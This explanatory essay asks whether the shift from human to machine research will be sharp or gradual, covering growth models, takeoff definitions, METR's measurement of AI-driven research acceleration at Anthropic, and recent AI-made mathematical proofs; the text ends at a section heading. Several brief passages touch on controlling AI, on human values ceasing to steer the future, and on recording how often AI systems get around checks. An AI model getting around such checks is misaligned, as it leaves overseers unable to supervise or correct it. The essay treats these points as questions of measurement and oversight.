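# Will the shift from human to machine innovation be sharp or gradual?

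## What it means for machines to take over innovation

Innovation is the production of new ideas, designs and methods that let people make or do more with the same resources, such as a hardier strain of wheat or a faster sorting algorithm. For most of history, people did nearly all of this work. Computers began taking over parts of it in the twentieth century, starting with calculations that research assistants used to do by hand, and have since taken over larger parts. For example, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AI systems now also do part of the research needed to build better AI systems.

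Automation of research means machines doing research tasks that people used to do. It is partial while some tasks still need a person, and full when none do. Economists and forecasters disagree about whether the pace of progress will jump suddenly or rise slowly during the move from partial to full automation. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the word "sharp" for different events.

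### Why growth depends on ideas

An economy can produce more by adding workers and equipment, or by finding better ways to use the ones it has. Adding equipment alone brings diminishing returns. A farmer's second tractor helps less than the first, and a fifth would sit mostly unused. Ideas don't have this limit because they are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person can use them without leaving less for anyone else. A thousand farms can follow the same planting schedule at once. In the simplest version of their model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) write output as the stock of technology times the number of workers. Output per worker therefore equals the stock of technology, and living standards rise exactly as fast as new ideas add to that stock.

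So the long-run question becomes what determines the arrival of ideas. Most of the recent work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the idea production function, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes as

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the existing stock of technology and Ȧ ("A-dot") is the rate at which research adds to it. L is research effort, which for now means the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The argument depends on the two exponents, λ and β. λ (lambda) measures duplication. When it is below one, researchers working at the same time partly repeat each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The larger it is, the more each advance adds to the difficulty of the next.

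The exponents λ and β determine two elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. The elasticity of new ideas to research effort is λ, so if λ is one half, one percent more researchers produce half a percent more new ideas. The elasticity of new ideas to existing technology is 1−β.

For example, suppose λ and β are both one half and technology grows at 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers quadruples overnight, the flow of ideas doubles (two is the square root of four) and growth rises to 4 percent. Suppose instead that the number of researchers stays the same while technology becomes four times better over many years. The flow of ideas also doubles, but it adds to a stock four times as large, so growth falls to 1 percent. Returning to 2 percent would take four times as many researchers. Real industries, from agriculture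 to semiconductors, have also needed ever more research effort to keep progress stable, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research (r). It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is one in this example.

Relying on human researchers limits growth in the equation, since people do not have more children because software improved. But better technology makes machine researchers cheaper or more capable, which raises L and leads to more technology.

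### From Good's machine to growth theory

The statistician I. J. Good described machines designing better machines long before economists did. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. In a passage that Vernor Vinge later reproduced in *Technological Singularity*, Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would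 build one before 2000.

Good's date was wrong, but the gap in his logic matters more. He showed that each machine could produce a better one, without showing how much better it would be or how long that would take. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, improvements can continue forever without adding up to more than twice the first.

A generation later, the economist Robin Hanson added thinking machines to a standard growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. As long as machines only assist people, world output in the model grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can replace workers, it grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. Part of the increase comes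 from cheap computers becoming more important to production, and the rest comes from a labour force that can grow as fast as demand for it. In one variant, where people keep some jobs because customers want a human, output doubles every 27 months.

Hanson fixed the rates of technological progress from outside the model to keep his estimates conservative. When he let technology improve with production experience instead, the results became very sensitive to small changes. Shifting some of the weight in production from people to computers, which lowered the elasticity of output to human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. With technology fixed from outside, the same change only cut it to 14 years. At an elasticity of 0.24, the version with learning had no steady growth path.

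In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, AI researcher Paul Christiano (2014) retold the standard account of how AI could speed up its own development. Suppose a year of effort halves the cost of the hardware and algorithms for doing some job. When AI supplies the effort, the first halving takes a year, but the same budget then buys twice as much AI effort, so the next halving takes six months and the one after takes three. Within a year of the first halving, the rate of progress is infinite.

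He did not believe the story in that form. It breaks down as intellectual effort meets diminishing returns, and when researchers become cheaper without becoming faster (halving the price of a researcher buys a second one, who may be no quicker than the first). He guessed that this would happen only very far past human level, and he expected growth rates to rise at least tenfold. Yet he also wrote that none of the changes he foresaw was likely to come in a discrete jump. He had one other worry, which he called more speculative, that human values would no longer be the only thing steering the future.

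Good's machine surpasses people at everything at once. Aghion and colleagues instead divided research into many tasks, from ordering supplies to solving equations, and asked what happens when machines take over some of them. If the tasks cannot easily replace one another, a one-off rise in automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, because the tasks people still do limit the pace of progress. Growth stays higher only while automation keeps advancing and concentrates the same people on fewer and fewer tasks. In their model, full automation can produce what they call a Type II growth explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a finite date. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate climbs without limit but is finite on any given day.

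Nobody needs to take the infinity literally, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. If a curve reaches infinity at some date, a force missing from the model must have taken over by then, but the curve may still describe the years before that date better than an exponential would.

### Four things that "sharp" can mean

Imagine a company whose 1,000 human researchers make its product 10 percent more efficient each year.

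Suppose a company whose product improves by 10 percent a year replaces all its human researchers over one weekend with machines that do equally good work at equal cost. The machines' share of innovation jumps from zero to 100 percent, but the product still improves at the same rate. Machines could also become able to do the research without taking it over. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable once AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost, but they note that people could still hold the jobs after that, because companies adopt slowly or regulators insist. The economist Matt Clancy describes a more gradual takeover in *What if we could automate invention?* In his worked version of the Aghion model, every task is essential and machines take over a steady 2.3 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Technology then advances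 at the same speed whether machines do 1 percent of the work or 99 percent.

Next the company buys enough machines to quadruple its research effort. With λ at one half, progress rises from 10 percent a year to 20. Hiring enough people could have had the same effect. But if β is also one half and the company adds no more machines, progress slows to 10 percent a year again after ten years, when the product is four times as efficient as it was at the start.

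Now suppose the product is the AI that does the research, so every improvement adds research effort. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress speeds up even without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It can be mild at first. A pace of progress that rises from 10 percent to 10.5 percent and keeps building on itself would qualify, and people outside the company might not notice for several years.

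Economic output is the remaining candidate, but in Hanson's figures its growth rises tenfold while the rates of technological progress stay where he set them. The opposite could also happen, with AI research accelerating while output barely responds. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy pays for. AI might keep getting better at cutting the cost of its own training, where a computer can check the result, but stay mediocre at work for which good training data are scarce.

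Even people who agree on the event can measure its duration from different starting points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified "takeoffs", meaning AI's passage from small to overwhelming influence, by how long they last. According to AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The group adds that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

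Davidson (2023), in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, instead estimated the time between AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He gave a 50 percent chance that this would take under three years when counting tasks across the world economy, and a 30 percent chance when counting only tasks within AI research. Both figures come from the same underlying forecast. They differ because he expected AI research to be automated first, so by the time AI could do 20 percent of tasks in the economy, it could do well over 20 percent of those in AI research and would already be speeding that research up. The estimates are now old, but the length of the transition still depends on which starting point is used.

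### Christiano's doubling test

To resolve the ambiguity, Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed a test based on world output statistics. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval, and fast otherwise. The same test can be applied with eight-year and two-year intervals. Even a slow takeoff would be rapid growth, since output must grow about 19 percent a year to double in four years.

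Christiano expected the slow outcome. He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) would have almost as large an impact as AGI itself. The world would therefore already be changing wildly before AGI was built. He conceded that nuclear weapons were one big historical exception to this pattern.

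The best argument Christiano could find for a sharp shift compares humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are our close evolutionary relatives but contribute nothing to science, so perhaps a slightly less than general AI would also be nearly useless until it suddenly became useful. Christiano thought the analogy weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers will tune every intermediate system to be useful. Evidence since then favours him on this point. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI systems that still fall short of people at parts of research have already become useful in finding better algorithms.

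The discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* revealed a weakness in the test. AI can improve smoothly for years and show up in world output only at the end. One commenter considered a case where AI substitutes perfectly for people, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 100, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output grows from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1, so the total grew from about 101 to 200 over those four years. Any growth in human output makes this a full doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

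If AI output instead rises tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling takes total output from about 112 to 225, after a rise of only 12 percent over the previous four years. By Christiano's test, this takeoff is fast, even though AI output grew exponentially at a constant rate throughout. The test is useful for judging how much warning economic statistics would give, but it is a poor way to tell whether innovation itself changed gradually. Readers of Christiano's post objected at the time that economic progress may not track technological progress.

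### Why full automation need not mean an explosion

Full automation is not enough by itself, and the idea production function shows why. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's "unquestionably" as an example of assuming that it is enough.

Suppose machines do all the research on AI, using a fixed stock of chips. Ord writes the amount of machine labour as L = C × A, computing power times the efficiency with which AI uses it, so doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. Putting this into the equation gives

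Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is one half and β is one, progress slows permanently even though every researcher is a machine. When efficiency doubles, research effort doubles, and the flow of new ideas rises by a factor of 1.4. But those ideas add to a stock twice as large, so the growth rate falls to about 70 percent of what it was. If the first doubling took a year, the next three take 1.4, 2 and 2.8 years.

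If β is instead one quarter and everything else stays the same, each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the one before, and the entire infinite series takes a little over six years. The two cases have the same degree of automation but differ in whether λ exceeds β, which has to be measured.

Clancy makes the same point by imagining robot inventors and describing technological progress as a staircase. Each step takes twice as much inventing as the last. If each step also lets the economy build ten times as many robots, a step that takes a century is followed by steps that take twenty years, four years, and less than a year. If each step brings fewer than twice as many robots, growth slows.

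Aghion and colleagues consider two reasons why new ideas have become harder for people to find, and AI may overcome only the first. The first is the burden of knowledge, meaning that human scientists have to spend ever longer learning earlier discoveries before they can add to them. An AI that can take in far more of the literature might avoid this burden, in which case estimates of β from human research would be too pessimistic. The second is that the easy discoveries have already been made, which better researchers cannot change.

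They also warn that, even with full automation and superintelligence, some essential input may not improve much. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated, while power stations have improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits. This is good evidence that an enormous advance in one input can leave total output almost unchanged, but weaker evidence about machines that take over thinking in general, since for most of that period computers did arithmetic and people chose what to compute.

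Time can also be the bottleneck. Each round of AI helping to build its successor takes time, called the generation time, and Ord shows that progress cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

### The order of the forecast

A forecaster first has to decide which of the four events to forecast, since evidence for one may have no bearing on another. The next step is to measure how much AI research machines already do and how much they discover in other fields. The forecaster needs those figures to estimate the strength of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues express that strength as the product of three elasticities: the return to research effort, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI's capabilities to better algorithms.

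This kind of estimate assumes that nothing runs short, so the forecaster next has to allow for the tasks that only people can do, and then for limits on computing power, data and physical experiments. The remaining feedback and the generation time together give a path for AI research over time. Extending that path to the economy takes a separate model of how new capabilities turn into output. The forecaster can then compare the result with past changes in growth and with how earlier predictions turned out. Whether people could steer what machines invent depends partly on how fast the shift happens, because they would have time to correct mistakes if the rise took decades but not if it took months.

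## Measure how much AI research machines already do

Most AI research happens inside a few companies, so outsiders have to infer how much of it machines do. They can look at how much code AI writes, ask researchers how much AI helps them, time people working with and without it, or test what it can do alone. They can also track how fast new models improve, although people, AI and bigger computers all contribute to that.

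These methods give very different numbers. In October 2026, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. Outside evaluators who spent eleven weeks with the company's data concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both numbers could be right, because how fast models improve depends on more than how fast researchers work.

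### Counting the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reported that the typical Anthropic engineer merged (added to the shared codebase) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been steady from 2021 to 2024. It began rising in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting lines for engineers to paste in, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Claude now writes more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code, according to Tom's Hardware.

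Engineers still direct and review the work, so writing 80 percent of the code isn't the same as doing 80 percent of the research. The eightfold increase is in lines of code, regardless of quality, and Favaro and Clark themselves call it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, looked at recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. It reported in a March 2026 entry in its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes.

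Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much research the extra code represents. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If every project needs fixed amounts of both, even instant coding can only double the number of projects, because the other work then fills the whole week. The amount of code would also double. An eightfold increase in code would then be impossible unless most of the extra code contributed nothing.

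So the code is useful only if coding can replace some of the other work. For example, a researcher can run six versions of an experiment instead of spending a day thinking about which one to run. The simplest formula that allows this is called Cobb-Douglas. In it, the researcher still spends half the week coding, and research output is the square root of the product of coding output and the output of all other work. Eight times the code then gives 2.8 times the research. If coding took only a third of the week, eight times the code would give twice the research.

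Kwa (2026) estimated the uplift from coding agents, meaning how many times more productive a researcher is with AI than without it, and got more than two in every standard model he tried. But he assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If each new line is worth half as much, the eightfold increase in code is effectively fourfold, and the uplift for a researcher who codes half the week falls from 2.8 to 2. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. A reader commenting on Kwa's note said the extra code let their team test product ideas more quickly and cheaply, but they found good ones about as often as before.

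### Asking researchers and timing them

Surveys can cover work that produces no code, and the gains that Anthropic's staff report have risen quickly. One of the company's earlier system cards (the technical document that accompanies a new model) reported a median uplift of twofold and a mean above threefold among heavy users, according to wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong. For the Mythos model, the figure was fourfold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the twelvefold estimate of October 2026 was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

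It is hard to know what people mean by such an answer. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reads the figure of four strictly. On that reading, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI if every technical employee worked four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The piece calls a gain that large very unlikely. People who answered "four" may have been thinking only of the tasks they gave to Claude.

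People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they had access to AI tools, yet they thought AI was making them faster. The trial tested the AI of early 2025 in one particular setting, and today's systems are far more capable, so the slowdown no longer applies. But the developers misjudged the direction of the effect on work they had just done, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people to put a precise multiple on AI's effect.

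Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find an upper bound on the productivity gain without relying on anyone's impressions. A transcript shows what the AI did, so an analyst can estimate how long a person would have needed for the same work. But researchers also give AI some jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and those save no time.

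Anthropic nevertheless relied on a staff survey when it argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and objected that the survey had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

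A more serious objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much machines might speed up research before they could do all of it. By October, METR thought this was probably happening at Anthropic.

### Testing what AI can do alone

Test scores don't depend on how productive people feel. Anthropic repeatedly asks new models to speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast, Tom's Hardware reports. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

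METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR previously estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. After METR revised its set of tasks in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three to four months. The paper forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, at the same rate once it took up a sizeable part of their computing budgets.

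Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks used to measure the time horizon. By its count, 66 of the 170 tasks in METR's original suite were single steps that take a person at most thirty seconds, 97 were software tasks lasting from about a minute to thirty hours, and only seven were complex AI research tasks of eight hours or more. METR has since added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which answers part of the criticism. But the time horizon still measures what AI can do on its own, and a company may use the same AI only under close supervision, or hardly at all.

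Capability scores instead measure the result of all the research, whether humans or machines did it. A single benchmark is of little use here because its scores stop rising once models answer nearly every question correctly. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so researchers can compare models from different years.

Even with a good index, it is hard to tell whether progress has changed speed. Epoch AI fits seven kinds of curve to the data, including a straight line, a line that can bend once, an exponential, and a curve that allows for both a jump and a change of slope with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A one-off jump and a lasting increase in speed look much alike for the first few models after a change, but after a one-off jump progress returns to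 its old pace.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. A trend line through the best model from any company could steepen in the same way if a company whose models had always improved faster took the lead.

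### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR avoided this problem by studying a single company from the inside. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and records of how much the company used AI. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

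Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They judged this from all the evidence, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

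The uncertainty is wider than that interval, which, as Brinsa explains, covers only the error in each model's score. Capability has no natural unit like the metre, so to say how much better one model is than another, analysts have to assume something about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Alternative assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

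When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later change. If the true earlier rate was a third higher than recorded, the 1.9 estimate for Anthropic would fall to 1.4.

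But the newest models make a lasting change more plausible, though they cover only a few months. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and it gave 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reports. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could still attribute the whole change to one jump when Mythos arrived.

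### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

The 80 percent is a share of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, not of all its progress. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace would have risen by 20 percent without AI. AI has therefore multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2).

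Most of that contribution comes from helping people. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers did describe "signs of life", and METR expects such contributions to matter more soon. Automation at Anthropic is therefore still partial, but progress there has probably sped up a good deal.

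It is harder to say whether the gains extend to less well-defined work. The index mostly covers tasks with checkable results, so METR may have overestimated the acceleration in general ability. But METR noted that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this finding and changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

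### The redacted evidence

METR submitted a full report of about a hundred pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the risks METR worries about. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

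Thezvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence supports a stronger case than the published figures do. That may be true, because most of the team settled on a doubling when the benchmark analysis alone would have allowed a much smaller number. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing the evidence would let other people try to interpret it, but might not settle the matter.

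METR disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### Why twelvefold uplift can mean only a doubling

The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat, in which employees voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right about their own work, progress could have only doubled.

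Nobody's job consists entirely of tasks that AI speeds up. Someone who becomes twelve times as fast at half of a job, and no faster at the rest, finishes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI provides the same speedup on 90 percent of the job, the person finishes it only 5.7 times as fast. People may also count work they would never have done by hand. An engineer who has Claude build twelve small tools in a day might say that AI did twelve days' work, but without AI the engineer would have built only the one that mattered.

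Discoveries also increase less than proportionally with research effort. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and researchers duplicate some of one another's work. If the duplication exponent λ is one half, twelve times the effort produces about 3.5 times as many new ideas.

Finally, models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and METR found no acceleration in its growth. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growth in computing power and half from new ideas. If ideas now arrive 3.5 times as fast and computing power grows at its old rate, the overall pace is half of 1 plus half of 3.5, or about 2.2 times what it was. So a twelvefold increase in research effort would slightly more than double the rate at which capability scores rise.

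Nobody knows the right values for these calculations, and the true uplift is probably well below twelve. But whatever the values, if computing power is still growing at the same rate, the overall pace of progress can double only if the part due to research more than doubles.

### A doubling as a warning threshold

Whether the factor is above or below two also matters for Anthropic's safety commitments. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, the company acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company considered it more likely too high than too low but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

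KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR suggested that describing a factor of 1.97 as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two, although the latter is accurate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the October assessment that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

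The measurements are too rough to settle whether the company has crossed such a line, so someone has to make a judgment. If the estimate is 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the true value could be well below two or well above it. If they wait for a clearer answer, the company trains its next models in the meantime.

### Records that would show more

AI companies could record much more about how their research changes. The simplest addition would be a log of how much time researchers spend coding, checking AI output and choosing experiments. Nobody would then have to assume that coding takes half their time. If researchers spent less and less time on a task while the company did as much of it as before, machines would be taking it over.

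Spending is another indicator. As machines do more of the research, companies should spend more of their research budgets on computing relative to salaries. Analysts would have to separate spending on running AI assistants from spending on training new models, because a company can train a larger model without automating anything. Anthropic already tracks what it spends on running AI agents, and METR saw those figures.

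Companies could also record what AI systems may do without a person's approval, how much of the systems' output someone reviews, and how often the systems get around checks. These records would show whether supervision is keeping up with the work, which a capability score cannot show. It would also help to know whether safety research is speeding up as much as research on making AI more capable. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR had reached any conclusion.

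## Measure machine-made discoveries outside AI research

Outsiders can see more of what machines discover outside AI research, because mathematicians, medical researchers and security experts publish many of their results. It is harder to decide how much of a discovery to credit to the machine. When journalists report that AI has solved a problem, a person may have had the main idea and left the details to the AI, or may have typed one sentence and left the rest to the AI.

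Machine-made discoveries differ in whether a person or a machine chose the problem, found the method, did the work, and checked the result. People and machines can split these four tasks. A pocket calculator, for example, does all the work of a long division, but its user chose the numbers and knew that division was the right method. Research in a field is fully automated only when machines can do all four tasks.

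### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed, in effect, that prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as possible. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this claim, which he had found with Claude.

Alpöge chose the problem. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish broadcaster that he dreamed of solving it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

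Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the method. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settled a comparable question in an easier setting. Part of that argument uses calculus and fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced that part with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many the proof needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

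Claude did most of the work, judging by the length of the proof. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A machine-written draft in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long, which would take almost a year and a half to read at a page a minute, eight hours a day.

Computers therefore had to check the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the code the next day and found every step valid. A checker can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its main library of definitions compared the statement with the accepted one and confirmed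 that they match.

People might have proved the hypothesis soon anyway. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If the proof is correct, AI brought the discovery forward by much less than the problem's 167-year history suggests.

### Local smoothing and the October results

The machines' share was larger in October, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. Christopher Sogge posed the conjecture in 1991, and it implies that waves can stay extremely focused for only a short time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. Two other well-known conjectures follow from the full result.

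People supplied the problem, and the models found the method and wrote the proof. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the key step was a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a computer-checked version the next day. The company then asked outside experts what to do with the proof, and they advised publishing the raw output so that anyone could study it. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?* reports that OpenAI does not seek academic credit for what its internal models find, and wants people to get credit for explaining the results.

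Earlier the same month, people had done even less to choose the problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026), OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with the same prompt, and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. If each group counts as one solved problem, the model solved about 9 percent of the problems. It used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. People had picked the list, but nobody had to judge in advance which problems were ready to be solved.

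Models sometimes produce results on problems nobody gave them. In August an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. In November an OpenAI model wrote a long proof about the speed of matrix multiplication (multiplying grids of numbers). Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one of the proof's intermediate steps would itself be a major theorem if specialists confirm it. The step sets a minimum size for circuits that check a list for duplicates, a question researchers had been stuck on since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced this result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science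 problem*.

The models still depend heavily on methods that people invented. In May, OpenAI's model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a page can be one unit apart. The model used tools that number theorists had known for decades, though mathematicians had thought it far-fetched to apply them to a basic problem in plane geometry. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of Erdős's problems, noted that a person would have needed to doubt Erdős, spend serious time on a disproof and know a specialised branch of number theory to find the disproof.

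Yuen describes a similar case in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. An AI proof started where his own 2016 paper had stopped and went past the limits of his strategy. A month before, he had tried an earlier model, GPT 5.5, on the same problem and made little progress.

### What a computer check leaves to people

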